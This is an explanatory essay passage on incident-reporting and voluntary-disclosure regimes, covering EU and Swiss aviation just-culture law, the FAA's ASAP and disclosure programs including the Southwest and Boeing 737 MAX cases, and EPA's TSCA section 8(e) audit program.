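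It is harder to say whether traffic became safer. Many of the new reports described situations that could have led to an aircraft or vehicle entering a runway in use, and the authority and the companies took "focussed action", according to the conference paper. Naviair thought it was gathering and sharing information better. Neither the action nor Naviair's opinion is a measure of accidents, which are too rare in a country of Denmark's size to show a trend over two years. Better reporting is the more likely explanation for the tripled losses of separation, but they could in principle include some real deterioration.

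A study for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, found improvement in every aspect of air traffic management safety except the reporting and sharing of incidents, according to FlightGlobal. A Eurocontrol official blamed the poor reporting on the lack of legal protection in most European states. These findings suggest that reporting was only one of several ways to make air traffic safer, and that a law like Denmark's could have done much to increase reporting in other countries.

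### The European regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) replaced an earlier directive and applied a similar combination of duty and protection across all member states. *Reporting culture*, from the Finnish transport agency Traficom, quotes the regulation's definition of an occurrence, which covers any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if nobody corrects it. The definition therefore includes near-misses as well as accidents.

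Captains, air traffic controllers, mechanics and airport staff are among those who must report. EASA's *How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?* explains that a second regulation, from 2015, lists the events they must report. They have 72 hours after learning of an event to report it, and their employer then has another 72 hours to notify the national authority. Airlines and authorities must also run a voluntary reporting channel for events not on the list and for people not required to report.

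The regulation also requires employers to act on reports. An employer that identifies a safety risk must send the authority its preliminary analysis and any planned measures within 30 days of the report, and should normally finish the analysis within three months. This addresses the problem in the 1974 United Airlines case, where an honest report led to little more than a notice to the airline's own crews.

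The regulation defines just culture as one in which front-line staff are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions that fit their experience and training, but in which gross negligence, willful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. Several protections follow from this:

- Authorities may not use reports to assign blame or liability.
- States must not bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent violations that they know about only because someone reported them, but this is subject to national criminal law.
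- In disciplinary or administrative proceedings, nobody may use a report against the person who sent it or anyone it mentions.
- Employers may not penalize staff on the basis of what a report contains.

States can offer stronger protection. According to GAIN, the British aviation authority already had a policy much like the second of these. It did not prosecute inadvertent violations that it learned of only through a report, unless they involved gross negligence.

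*European Union Regulations* reproduces the wording of the exceptions, which remove protection for willful misconduct and for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure to take the care that was evidently required. The second exception applies only if the conduct also caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised aviation safety. A controller who forgets about an aircraft during a busy hour would probably keep the protection. Turning off a collision alarm because the noise is annoying would probably forfeit it, even if no harm results.

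### Who draws the line

An employer usually decides first, when a manager applies the organization's internal just culture rules to a report. Each organization must write these rules after consulting staff representatives. An employee who thinks the manager applied them wrongly can complain to a state-designated body. The aviation authority decides whether to take administrative action. But prosecutors and judges decide whether the event was a crime, and the regulation does not require them to use its definition of gross negligence. Under the regulation, aviation authorities and the justice system are to agree in advance on how to balance the administration of justice with the need for safety information.

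Culpability is not an issue in most reports. James Reason, the psychologist who popularized the idea of just culture, wrote in the foreword to GAIN's guide that organizations that had tried it judged only about 10 percent of the actions contributing to bad events to be culpable. But someone deciding whether to report needs to know beforehand whether her own actions will be judged culpable.

New Zealand's aviation authority chose to act only against recklessness, although the law also made carelessness an offense. It concluded that it could not fully convince people that it would keep to this policy while the law stayed the same, and that the law's wording made many of them hesitate to report. The authority wanted parliament to change the law, as Denmark's parliament had done.

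Europe seems to have a similar problem. The European Commission reviewed the regulation five years after it took effect and found that it had increased the number and quality of reports, but that states and companies had difficulty implementing just culture.

### The Swiss prosecutions

Switzerland is the clearest example of what can happen when criminal law sets a stricter standard. It is not an EU member, but it applies much of EU aviation law under a treaty. The events below all happened before the EU adopted the regulation.

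Under Article 237 of the Swiss criminal code, anyone who negligently disrupts public traffic by road, water or air and thereby endangers life or limb faces up to three years in prison or a fine. Mueller (2020), in *Just Culture im Strafrecht*, argues that Swiss courts treat almost any lapse in care, however slight, as negligence and assume that everyone is always capable of the greatest possible care. Ordinary mistakes that just culture would excuse can therefore meet the offense's negligence requirement.

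Prosecutors charged three controllers over near-collisions in which nobody was hurt.

| Event | How close the aircraft came | Lower courts | Federal Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2011, two airliners taking off on crossing runways at Zurich | One braked to a stop just before the crossing | Acquitted in 2016, convicted on appeal in 2018 | Quashed the conviction in 2019 |
| August 2012, an airliner taking off and a light aircraft approaching at Zurich | About 265 meters horizontally and 30 vertically | Convicted in 2019, acquitted on appeal in 2021 | Upheld the acquittal in 2022 |
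| April 2013, two airliners at cruising altitudes | 1.5 kilometers horizontally and 198 meters vertically | Convicted in 2018 | Upheld the conviction in 2019 |

The 2013 case began when a Ryanair pilot asked to climb without giving his call sign. The controller did not ask who was calling and cleared a different Ryanair aircraft, whose crew ignored the clearance. The first pilot climbed anyway, toward a Portuguese airliner, until both crews responded to automatic warnings and took evasive action. VISCHER's *Conviction of air traffic controller* (2019), a law firm's commentary, describes the ruling as the first final conviction of a controller in Switzerland. The controller received a suspended penalty of 18,000 francs, and the pilot had already been punished separately.

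His lawyers argued that the flight paths would not have crossed and that modern aircraft carry collision warnings because people make mistakes. The judges still found a concrete danger, because the separation fell far short of the required 9.26 kilometers horizontally and about 305 meters vertically, and because evasive action was needed.

In the 2011 case, the controller had cleared both airliners for takeoff within a minute. One crew saw the other aircraft coming from the right and braked from 250 kilometers an hour. Prosecutors argued that the aircraft would have collided if that crew had started five seconds earlier and not braked. The appeal court convicted the controller because of what might have happened if the crew had waited for his order to stop. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court held in *6B_332/2019* (2019) that only actual events count. The controller had created an abstract danger,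 but the crew's presence of mind kept it from becoming a concrete one.

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *6B_427/2021* (2022) applied the same test to the 2012 case. The controller had twice told the light aircraft to turn away, an expert considered the risk from the airliner's wake low, and the judges found only a heightened abstract danger. According to the Supreme Court, the earlier acquittal rested on the lack of concrete danger, although Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control provider, said it had confirmed that its controller was not negligent.

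These outcomes depended mainly on how much danger arose, whereas under just culture they would depend on how badly the person behaved. A controller deciding whether to talk openly about a near-collision cannot easily predict how a court will judge it. The aircraft in the 2012 case came much closer together than those in 2013, yet only the 2013 controller has a conviction. The distinction makes more sense to a lawyer, since aircraft near an airport normally fly closer together and more slowly. But judging cases by the danger also makes prosecution most likely after the most dangerous near-misses, from which other controllers have the most to learn.

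Even the acquitted controllers paid a price. The 2011 case took more than eight years to resolve and the 2012 case almost ten.

### Whether the prosecutions reduced reporting

After the 2018 appeal verdict, Skyguide warned in m-q.ch's *Skyguide comments on safety culture* that the conviction jeopardized a deeply rooted safety culture. VISCHER doubted that open reporting could continue after the 2019 ruling. Skyguide had an interest in the outcome because it employs the controllers, and VISCHER wrote three weeks after the judgment. Both predictions are plausible, but they are not evidence that the number of reports fell.

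The wider literature does not settle the matter either. Dekker and Laursen, in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007), write that every system that moved to confidentiality saw a huge rise in reports. One of the works they cite for this is by Naviair's head of incident investigation, so their evidence partly overlaps with the Danish evidence. Their claim is also about what happens when protection is introduced, and reporting need not fall by as much when a court weakens that protection.

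A proper test would compare Swiss reports per flight before and after the verdicts. It would have to separate events that set off an alarm from those that only the controller noticed, because controllers can hide only the second kind. It would also have to account for the pandemic, which sharply reduced air traffic less than a year after the 2019 rulings.

Report counts could miss the main effect anyway, because a controller who cannot conceal a near-collision that triggered warnings in two cockpits can still decline to explain why it happened. Swiss safety investigators interview the people involved to prevent future accidents, and VISCHER's more specific worry is that controllers who speak candidly may incriminate themselves if the investigators' findings go straight to prosecutors.

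### The case for keeping criminal law available

The Swiss Federal Criminal Court's *CA.2021.5* (2021) records federal prosecutors' arguments in a case against a pilot whose aircraft had touched another during a formation flight. The prosecutors accepted that statements to safety investigators need protection, and said that prosecutors should interview suspects again with full procedural rights. But the lower court had gone further and excluded any part of the investigators' report that relied on statements people had not agreed to have used in court.

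The prosecutors replied that they had never seen those statements, so they could not tell which conclusions relied on them. If they could not use the report, they would have to hire their own experts and hold the wreckage and recordings until the case was over. Safety investigators would then have to wait for the evidence, possibly for years, so a broad use restriction could delay the lessons it was meant to encourage. The argument is serious, but it assumes that the two sets of investigators could not share the evidence or work from copies.

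In the 2012 case, prosecutors argued that the controller's misjudgment had created a risk that could have escalated, and that only chance and a level-headed flying instructor in the light aircraft had prevented deaths. If so, his luck did not reduce his fault. A driver who endangers others by a moment's inattention faces the same article of the criminal code, and it is not obvious why a professional responsible for hundreds of passengers should be treated more leniently. The best reply is that a controller's confession may expose a faulty procedure that hundreds of colleagues use, whereas a driver's teaches other drivers little.

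Victims have further reasons to want a trial, because a court questions witnesses in public and its investigation does not depend on the company or regulator whose decisions may have contributed to the event. In 2002 two aircraft under Skyguide's control collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. Five years later a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees, three of them managers, of negligent homicide. A reporting system that protects the controller on duty does not by itself hold anyone responsible for the low staffing that night. GAIN, which favors just culture, also warns that a blanket amnesty would lack credibility with employees and could conflict with natural justice.

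The Danish law accommodates most of these claims because its immunity does not cover accidents. Bereaved families can still see a prosecution, and gross negligence remains punishable even when nobody is hurt. Passengers on aircraft that nearly collided give up more, because they cannot read the report, and a controller who was careless but not grossly negligent faces no penalty if he filed it within 72 hours.

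## When US airlines report their own violations

The protections described so far mostly cover individuals, such as a pilot or controller who makes a mistake. An airline can also break the rules as a company, for instance by flying aircraft with overdue inspections. The FAA runs two voluntary reporting programs at airlines. Employees report through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), and the airline itself reports through the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. Neither has a neutral recipient like NASA, so the reports go to the employer, the agency that can impose penalties, or both.

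### The event review committee

American Airlines started the first Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) in 1994 as an experiment. By January 2009, 73 airlines had 172 programs, each covering one group of employees, such as pilots or mechanics. The FAA counted 767 programs at 262 companies in March 2025.

Each program is based on a written agreement between the airline, the FAA and usually a union. Each party appoints one member of an event review committee, so a manager, a union representative and an FAA inspector read the reports together. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) sets out the current rules.

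Suppose a first officer enters the wrong altitude and her aircraft climbs 600 feet too high before she corrects it. She reports this to the airline's ASAP manager, who passes it to the committee. The members may interview her. They then decide by consensus whether to accept the report, which means that each of them can live with the decision, even if some would have preferred another. If they cannot agree on a report about a possible violation, the FAA inspector decides alone. Since 2018, federal law has presumed that a report qualifies, so the committee needs a reason to exclude it. The reasons are:

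- The employee was reckless or knew that she was breaking a rule, with a narrow exception for emergencies in flight.
- The event seems to involve a crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification.
- The employee was not acting in her job at the time.
- She has repeated a violation that the committee already dealt with. In this case exclusion is optional.

If the committee accepts her report, the FAA takes no action against her. The committee may ask her to do extra training, which should not appear in her personnel file. If she doesn't complete the training, the committee excludes her report.

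The consequences of excluding a report depend on the reason. If the committee suspects a crime, drugs, alcohol or falsification, the FAA may use the whole report as evidence and the airline may use it for discipline. If the committee excludes a report for recklessness, the FAA may use only the basic facts, such as the flight number and the apparent violation, to start its own investigation. Reports to NASA have stronger protection, because the FAA may not use them even as leads.

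A report can also put pressure on colleagues. If the first officer's account implicates the captain, the committee can invite the captain to file his own report. If the captain declines, the committee refers his possible violation to the FAA for investigation.

### When the report is the only source

An earlier version of the rules, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2002), was in force when the disputes broke out in 2006. It defined a report as "sole-source" if everything the FAA knew about the event came from ASAP. The FAA closed such reports without action and accepted them even if they were late.

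If a controller had seen the first officer's climb on radar, the FAA would have had evidence besides the report. When such evidence alone would probably have led to enforcement, the FAA closed the accepted report with a warning notice or a letter of correction, neither of which carries a fine or a suspension.

Forgiving sole-source reports completely fits Kaplow and Shavell's model. If only two people in a cockpit know about an error, they have almost no chance of being caught, so their sanction if they report it should also be close to zero.

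Likewise, an airline could not discipline a pilot based on her report, but it could act on information it obtained independently. Pilots and airlines disagreed about how broadly this exception applied.

### Four programs that lapsed

At the time, an ASAP expired after two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to renew it. Pilots' programs lapsed at Delta in December 2006 and at American, US Airways and Comair in late 2008. In each case the airline and its pilots' union disagreed over how the airline treated pilots who had filed reports, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009).

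Delta wanted to interview pilots who had filed reports and sometimes give them extra check rides, in which an instructor tests a pilot's flying. Delta's managers said the union wanted a "hands-off" policy once a pilot had filed. American and its union could not agree on wording to limit discipline when the airline had learned of an event other than through a pilot's report. The union accused American of using the program to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses, NBC DFW reported, while the company said it had been willing to continue on the existing terms.

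Both positions are reasonable. If a pilot reports a badly flown approach and the airline disciplines him based on flight recorder data, the airline may have followed the rules, but his colleagues will see that he reported and was punished. However, if filing a report barred all discipline, a pilot who knew the airline had the data could protect himself by filing.

The effect of the lapses on reporting is hard to determine. Delta's pilots had no ASAP for more than two years. They could still write to NASA, as American pointed out to its own pilots, but those reports did not go to a committee that could change the airline's procedures. Nobody outside the airlines could count the missing reports, because the airlines held all the records. Confidentiality provisions kept the Transportation Department's inspector general from seeing ASAP data he had requested for an audit, and the FAA had no national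 figures to offer instead.

The Flight Safety Foundation and others estimated that about 98 percent of the information from voluntary programs would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. The foundation was campaigning for stronger legal protection at the time, and its estimate does not measure what happened at these four airlines.

Delta restored its program in January 2009, at the FAA's urging. American and its union agreed to restore theirs that March, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009), and US Airways had a new agreement by May. At Comair, the dispute spread to the mechanics, who withdrew from their own program in 2010. AIN's *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program* (2010) reports that their union accused both the airline and the FAA of punishing members for reporting.

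Comair's employees had another reason to be wary. In 2006 one of its aircraft tried to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people. In the litigation that followed, a federal judge upheld an order to release Comair's ASAP reports, noting that Congress could have protected them by law but had not. An FAA or airline promise not to use a report does not bind a court.

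The FAA has since removed the expiry date. Programs are now reviewed every two years, and any party can still withdraw at any time.

### What the inspector general found

The inspector general's audit, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009), began with a complaint about the death of a contract mechanic. He was killed in El Paso in January 2006 while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. The pilots filed a report under the program within 24 hours, and the program's committee accepted it. The FAA's member of the committee was a former pilot for the same airline. When another FAA inspector complained confidentially about the decision, the committee member passed the complaint to the airline and the union. The FAA proposed to fine the airline $55,000, and the pilots got letters of warning.

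The inspector general wanted the FAA to exclude accidents from ASAP, as the NASA system does, because investigators learn about them anyway. The FAA refused, arguing that employees trusted ASAP and might be more candid there than with a federal investigator. The inspector general answered that professionals would understand their duty to be candid with investigators. The Swiss cases in the previous section suggest this was optimistic, at least where a witness could face charges. But the FAA's argument also had a weakness, because the ASAP committee's records stay at the airline, so what employees disclose to it is of limited use to anyone else.

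The auditors also found that some committee members saw ASAP as an amnesty and believed that even extra training was inappropriate. In the FAA's surveys, 50 percent of respondents reported this perception in 2005, 16 percent in 2006 and 25 percent in 2007. The 2006 survey had only 12 participants, so 16 percent was about two people, and the figures cannot show a trend.

A more serious problem was that little came of the reports. One airline collected 310 of them in a quarter and identified three safety improvements. FAA inspectors sent the agency quarterly summaries, but these usually gave the number of reports and not their subjects, so the agency could not tell whether several airlines had the same problem, as United and TWA had in 1974.

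Some problems, such as missed checklist items, appeared in one quarterly summary after another. The inspector general took this as a sign that the airline's program was ineffective. It may have been, but the repeated reports could also mean that crews were still willing to report their mistakes. Only an independent measure of how often crews missed items could show which explanation was right.

### How an airline discloses a violation

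The Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program is for violations by the airline itself. An airline might discover, for example, that a maintenance checklist left out a required step and that it has been flying 12 aircraft without it. FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) lists five conditions for escaping a fine:

1. The airline told the FAA immediately, at most 24 hours after detecting the violation and before the FAA learned of it by other means.
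2. The violation was neither reckless nor intentional.
3. It does not call into question whether the airline is qualified to operate.
4. The airline took immediate action, satisfactory to the FAA, to end the conduct that caused the violation.
5. It has developed, or is developing, a "comprehensive fix" and a schedule that satisfy the FAA.

In the example, the airline would stop flying the 12 aircraft until mechanics had done the missing step. The comprehensive fix would then have to prevent a repeat of the violation. The airline would look for the root cause, perhaps a faulty procedure for revising checklists, and correct it. It would then have to audit itself to check that the correction had worked. The FAA closes the case only when it is satisfied with all of this.

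Until 2015, an airline that met the conditions received a letter of correction instead of a fine. The letter set out the fix and the dates for completing it. The FAA now closes the case with an email.

The waiver is more generous than Kaplow and Shavell or Arlen and Kraakman recommended, since both pairs would still fine a company for violations it reports. Under the FAA's program, an airline that saves money by understaffing its maintenance department can disclose the resulting violations and pay only to fix them. But the FAA can refuse to cover reckless violations, and it decides case by case whether to cover repeated ones.

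Rejection is a serious risk for the airline because the FAA may use the entire content of a rejected disclosure as evidence, which it generally may not do with an employee's report to ASAP. Suppose, for illustration, that the fine is $1 million and the FAA has a 10% chance of discovering the violation by itself. Staying silent then costs the airline $100,000 on average. Disclosing costs $50,000 on average if the FAA rejects 5% of disclosures, but $200,000 if it rejects 20%. If there is no penalty for concealment and there are no other losses, disclosing saves money only if rejection is less likely than discovery. If the FAA applied its conditions very strictly, it would therefore receive fewer disclosures.

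The two programs reinforce each other. ASAP protects employees who report, so a mechanic who notices the missing step is more likely to report it. The FAA inspector on the committee will read the report, so the airline can't expect to keep the violation quiet. But the rules let the FAA accept the airline's disclosure even if the agency first heard of the violation through ASAP. The airline can therefore still have the penalty waived, which gives it a reason to come forward and fix the problem.

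### Southwest Airlines

After fatigue cracks turned up in older Boeing 737s, the FAA ordered airlines to inspect the planes' fuselages repeatedly. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, Southwest discovered on March 14, 2007, that it had missed some of these inspections, and it told its principal maintenance inspector at the FAA the next day. The violation affected 46 aircraft. FAA inspectors later told Congress that some were as much as 30 months overdue for inspection, and the Center for Public Integrity reported that the 46 planes had made more than 60,000 flights in violation of the order.

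The FAA requires airlines to ground aircraft in this condition, and its inspectors are supposed to make sure they do. The FAA inspector responsible for Southwest did not tell the airline to ground them. The FAA accepted the disclosure, and the aircraft kept carrying passengers for about another week, on 1,451 flights by the FAA's later count. Mechanics eventually found cracks in several of the aircraft. The Washington Times (2008) also reported an accusation that Southwest flew the aircraft after telling the FAA it had stopped. If so, Southwest disclosed its past violation honestly but falsely said the violation had ended.

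Other FAA inspectors objected. One of them, Bobby Boutris, reviewed the aircraft records and became a whistleblower. He testified before a House committee on April 3, 2008, along with colleagues and managers from the FAA's Dallas-area office. Managers suspected that the inspector who had let Southwest keep flying was too close to the airline, according to PBS's *FAA inspectors claim agency was lax on safety enforcement*. The Transportation Department's inspector general, Calvin Scovel, told the committee that the FAA relied too heavily on airlines. MPR News' *Inspector General calls for better airline safety inspections* (2008) also quotes him calling for the FAA to do more to protect employees who report safety problems.

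The FAA had proposed a then-record fine of $10.2 million the month before the hearing. In March 2009 Southwest settled for $7.5 million, which would double if the airline failed to make the safety improvements in the agreement. The settlement was about $125 for each of the 60,000 flights.

Southwest reported the missed inspections promptly, but it did not meet the fourth condition because it kept flying the aircraft. Only grounding the aircraft could have ended the violation immediately, whether or not the original lapse was deliberate. The later flights could hardly have met the second condition either, since Southwest knew by then that the inspections had been missed.

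The fourth condition was weak because, in practice, one inspector who worked with Southwest every day decided whether the airline's action was "satisfactory to the FAA". The waiver then protected an airline that had admitted a violation and was still committing it. The problem became public because other inspectors were willing to take it to people above him.

Under the current rules, a senior manager in the FAA office must agree before an inspector accepts or closes a disclosure. A 2012 law also requires the FAA to confirm that a violation with the same root causes has not come up before. These changes make it harder for one friendly inspector to excuse an airline, although a manager who relies on the inspector's account could still miss aircraft the airline never grounded.

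An airline that disclosed a violation and grounded its aircraft would have kept the waiver. The fine could still have discouraged other airlines from disclosing, since Southwest had come forward and received a record penalty. After the case became public, the FAA announced audits of the airlines' compliance, and Southwest, Delta, American and United grounded hundreds of aircraft for inspection. Some of those aircraft may have been in compliance, but the prospect of an audit evidently led airlines to check things they had not been checking closely enough.

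### The turn toward correction in 2015

In 2015 the FAA extended its lenient approach to violations that nobody had reported. Under what it now calls its Compliance Program, an inspector who finds an honest mistake can settle it with training or a better procedure, without a formal finding of violation. The FAA still penalizes reckless or intentional conduct and those unwilling to fix a problem. On October 1 of that year, it also stopped issuing warning notices and letters of correction for accepted ASAP reports, and stopped requiring them for airlines' disclosures.

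In a notice to inspectors, the FAA predicted that employees would report more as a result. Fear of even a mild letter may well have kept some people from reporting. But the change also reduced the incentive to report. If the FAA responds to an honest violation with training whether the airline reports it or an inspector finds it, the airline gains little by reporting first.

In the program's first years, the FAA did not try to find out which of these effects was larger. GAO reported in 2020 that the FAA had not evaluated whether the program improved safety, and that no single office was responsible for overseeing it. Inspectors were following the policy by using compliance actions more and formal enforcement less, but the same shift would appear whether airlines were fixing their problems or the FAA was overlooking them.

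The inspector general examined Southwest again that year and found little improvement in the FAA's oversight of it. According to Courthouse News, Southwest had made more than 150,000 flights with 88 used jets it had bought that did not meet American standards. The people Southwest hired to approve the jets passed 71 of them in one day, although approving a single aircraft normally takes three to four weeks. In a separate investigation of whistleblowers' complaints, the FAA's internal auditors found that the agency knew required inspections were incomplete when it let Southwest fly the jets. The auditors could not confirm that mechanics had been pressured to sign off on unfinished work, because those allegations were too general to investigate.

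Southwest alone can't show whether a national policy worked, and its relationship with the FAA showed little sign of good oversight even well before 2015. A better test would have had inspectors check a random sample of aircraft at many airlines before and after the change, and compared their findings with the airlines' disclosures.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a flight control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

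Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. A House investigation found in 2020 that Boeing had agreed to cut Southwest's price by $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. The FAA group that decided what training to require believed that MCAS would operate only in a rare high-speed maneuver. In November 2016, two of Boeing's technical pilots learned that it would also operate at much lower speeds, such as those soon after takeoff. They did not tell the group, which left MCAS out of its training report. Pilots' manuals then left it out as well.

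The House investigators found that Boeing had earlier failed to tell the FAA about the result of a 2012 simulator test. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, while the safety assumptions allowed pilots about four. He considered the result catastrophic.

Boeing admitted the technical pilots' deception in January 2021, in an agreement with the Justice Department to defer prosecution for conspiracy to defraud the United States. It agreed to pay about $2.5 billion:

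| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to airlines | $1.77 billion |
| Fund for the families of those who died | $500 million |
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million |

The criminal penalty equaled the amount prosecutors calculated Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. By Becker's reasoning, that is too low to deter, because Boeing might never have been caught. The compensation and the long grounding of the MAX cost Boeing far more, but only because two aircraft crashed. Boeing received no credit for voluntary disclosure, and prosecutors said its early responses had frustrated their investigation for six months. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022. In 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the agreement. The two sides reached a new agreement in 2025, under which Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion. A judge dismissed the criminal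 case that November.

FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016), dated a month before Boeing's technical pilots learned about the change to MCAS, gave aircraft makers a disclosure program of their own. But it dealt with violations of FAA rules, and its waiver of fines would have been little help in this case because the main cost of telling the FAA about MCAS in 2016 was commercial. Regulators might have required simulator training, airlines would have objected, and Boeing would have owed Southwest its discount.

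Good relations with the FAA did not reduce that cost. They may have made discovery less likely, because the FAA had delegated much of the MAX's certification to Boeing employees and depended on the company to explain what its software did. An FAA official who trusted Boeing's description of MCAS had no particular reason to test it at low speed. The Senate Commerce Committee found that even after the crashes, when the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, Boeing inappropriately influenced the agency's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

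## Chemical companies and the duty to report dangerous findings

The FAA's disclosure program is for airlines that have broken a rule, so it does not cover an alarming test result when no rule was broken. American chemical companies have had to report such results since January 1, 1977. Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company that learns one of its chemicals may be dangerous must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), even if the chemical has not harmed anyone.

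The duty grew out of a concern that manufacturers had not promptly disclosed what they knew. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* gives the example of vinyl chloride, which turned out to cause a rare liver cancer in workers.

### What a company must report

Under Section 8(e), anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must inform EPA immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical poses a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. They don't have to report if they know that EPA already has adequate information.

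EPA judges whether a risk is substantial by how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. Most effects count only if significant exposure is possible. For the most serious health effects, EPA gives exposure little weight and treats the chemical's presence on the market as enough evidence of exposure.

Suppose a company tests a new solvent on rats, and the exposed rats develop significantly more benign tumors than unexposed rats. According to EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), the company must report the tumors even if the solvent is still in the laboratory and the company believes nobody is exposed to it.

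EPA spelled this out because some companies had been dismissing such results. A company might set the tumors against two earlier studies that found none, conclude that the weight of the evidence pointed to no risk, and report nothing. EPA told companies not to do this with serious effects, and not to consider the chemical's economic or social benefits. It reasoned that information can support a conclusion of risk well before anyone has proved the risk. But EPA acknowledges that its guidance, unlike the duty to report, is not binding, which leaves a company some room to argue that a result fell short of the threshold.

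Companies had 15 working days to report until June 2003, when EPA changed the deadline to 30 calendar days, according to EPA's *Supporting Statement for a Request for OMB Review*. EPA's *Reporting Requirements* sets out separate deadlines for contamination. A company must telephone immediately about an emergency but has 90 days to report other cases.

A toxicologist who finds the tumors may worry that her manager will suppress the result. According to J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides, under EPA's policy a company's internal reporting procedure must include telling employees whether the company passed their findings on. If it did not, the company must tell them that the law protects their right to report to EPA directly. The toxicologist, like a pilot writing to NASA, does not need her employer's permission to do so.

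Section 8(e) does not require anyone to test a chemical. A company that never tests a solvent on rats has no tumors to report, a gap Polinsky and Shavell identified in disclosure rules. EPA can partly fill this gap by ordering tests under another section of the act, and it uses Section 8(e) reports to develop those orders, according to its *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)*. Nearly all reports come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because they can afford toxicity tests.

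EPA screens each report soon after it arrives. The screening is not a full risk assessment, and a report does not necessarily lead to regulation. The public can read any part of a report that the company has not claimed as confidential. Many companies have told EPA that a finding led them to warn workers and customers, change labels or manufacturing, or stop production, but EPA does not count how many have done so.

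### The Compliance Audit Program

By early 1991, several enforcement cases had convinced EPA that some companies were not reporting as they should. Companies complained that EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, and that very high penalties discouraged them from auditing old studies and reporting what they found. EPA denied changing its interpretation but acted on the complaint about penalties.

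That complaint had some logic to it. A company that reports its rat tumors on time pays nothing, because finding them is not an offense. The law penalizes only concealment, and the penalty grows with each day the company fails to report. Under a formula that EPA later used in its case against DuPont, a company that withheld an ordinary study for five years in the 1980s would owe $25,000 for the first day and a thirtieth of that for each later day, or about $1.5 million. Without a discount for confessing, the company would certainly owe this sum if it came forward, but if it stayed silent, it would owe the money only if EPA found out. A company lawyer who discovered the study would therefore do best, financially, to keep it hidden, and raising the penalty would not change that.

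The Compliance Audit Program, which EPA opened on February 1, 1991, replaced the daily penalties with fixed prices. Companies had to sign up and agree to audit their files on these terms:

- They would pay $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other.
- No company would pay more than $1 million in total.
- EPA would seek no further penalty for the lateness of any study they submitted.
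- If they left out a study and EPA later decided it was reportable, the ordinary penalties would apply.
- A company official had to certify that the final report was true, accurate and complete.

EPA also warned companies that stayed out that it intended to "actively pursue violations".

In the first version of the agreement, each study a company submitted counted as a violation of the law, and people suing over the same chemical could have used that. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (1991) explains that EPA changed the terms in April after hearing from the industry. Companies would now neither admit nor deny a violation, and all of a company's submissions would count as one prior offense if it broke section 8(e) again. EPA also promised a guide with about 150 examples of past reports and gave companies until February 1992 to finish.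 The program ran until May 1996, and EPA announced the settlements that October.

In all, 123 companies took part. The table combines the counts that EPA published in 2013 with its more recent total of 25,222 reports.

| Reports under section 8(e) | Number | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Through the audit program | About 10,500 | Not applicable |
| All others, January 1977 to November 2013 | About 8,750 | About 240 |
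| November 2013 to mid-December 2025 | About 5,970 | About 500 |

The program therefore brought in more reports than the ordinary duty produced in almost 37 years.

The average participant submitted about 85 studies, which would have cost it about $510,000 if none involved humans. At the same rate, all 10,500 studies would have cost $63 million without the cap. With the cap, the companies together cannot have paid more than $123 million. Granta Nakayama, then EPA's head of enforcement, mentions in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (2005) that several of them paid the full $1 million. A company had to submit at least 67 human studies or 167 others to owe that much.

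### Why so many studies came in

Under the program, a company that reported the five-year-old study paid $6,000, instead of the $1.5 million it would owe if EPA found the study first. A company with nothing else to lose from disclosure therefore gained by submitting the study if EPA had more than a 0.4 percent chance of finding it. The recent enforcement cases and the warning to non-participants made the chance look higher than that. Kaplow and Shavell's theory, published three years later, predicts the companies' response.

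The companies also knew before they opened their files that they would pay at most $1 million in penalties, whatever they found. Signing committed a company to the audit, so the program also dealt with companies that preferred not to know what was in their files. A company could check its files quietly before it signed, but it had only a few months to do so.

Once a company reached the cap, submitting more studies added nothing to its penalty, while leaving one out still risked the full penalty. A cautious lawyer would submit everything that might conceivably count. EPA anticipated this in April 1991, when it said it did not want companies to conclude that a "data dump" was their best option.

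Some of the 10,500 studies were probably harmless, and companies had honestly judged others not to be reportable, so the total is not a count of hidden dangers. But if only one in five met the threshold, EPA had still missed 2,100 dangerous findings, almost nine years' worth of ordinary reports at the rate before 2013. The law had required these reports for 14 years, with penalties of up to $25,000 a day, but the penalties alone had evidently not made companies submit them.

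It is harder to say how much of the response came from the discount rather than the threat, because EPA announced both in the same notice. The two may also have depended on each other, since a discount is worth little to a company that expects never to be caught.

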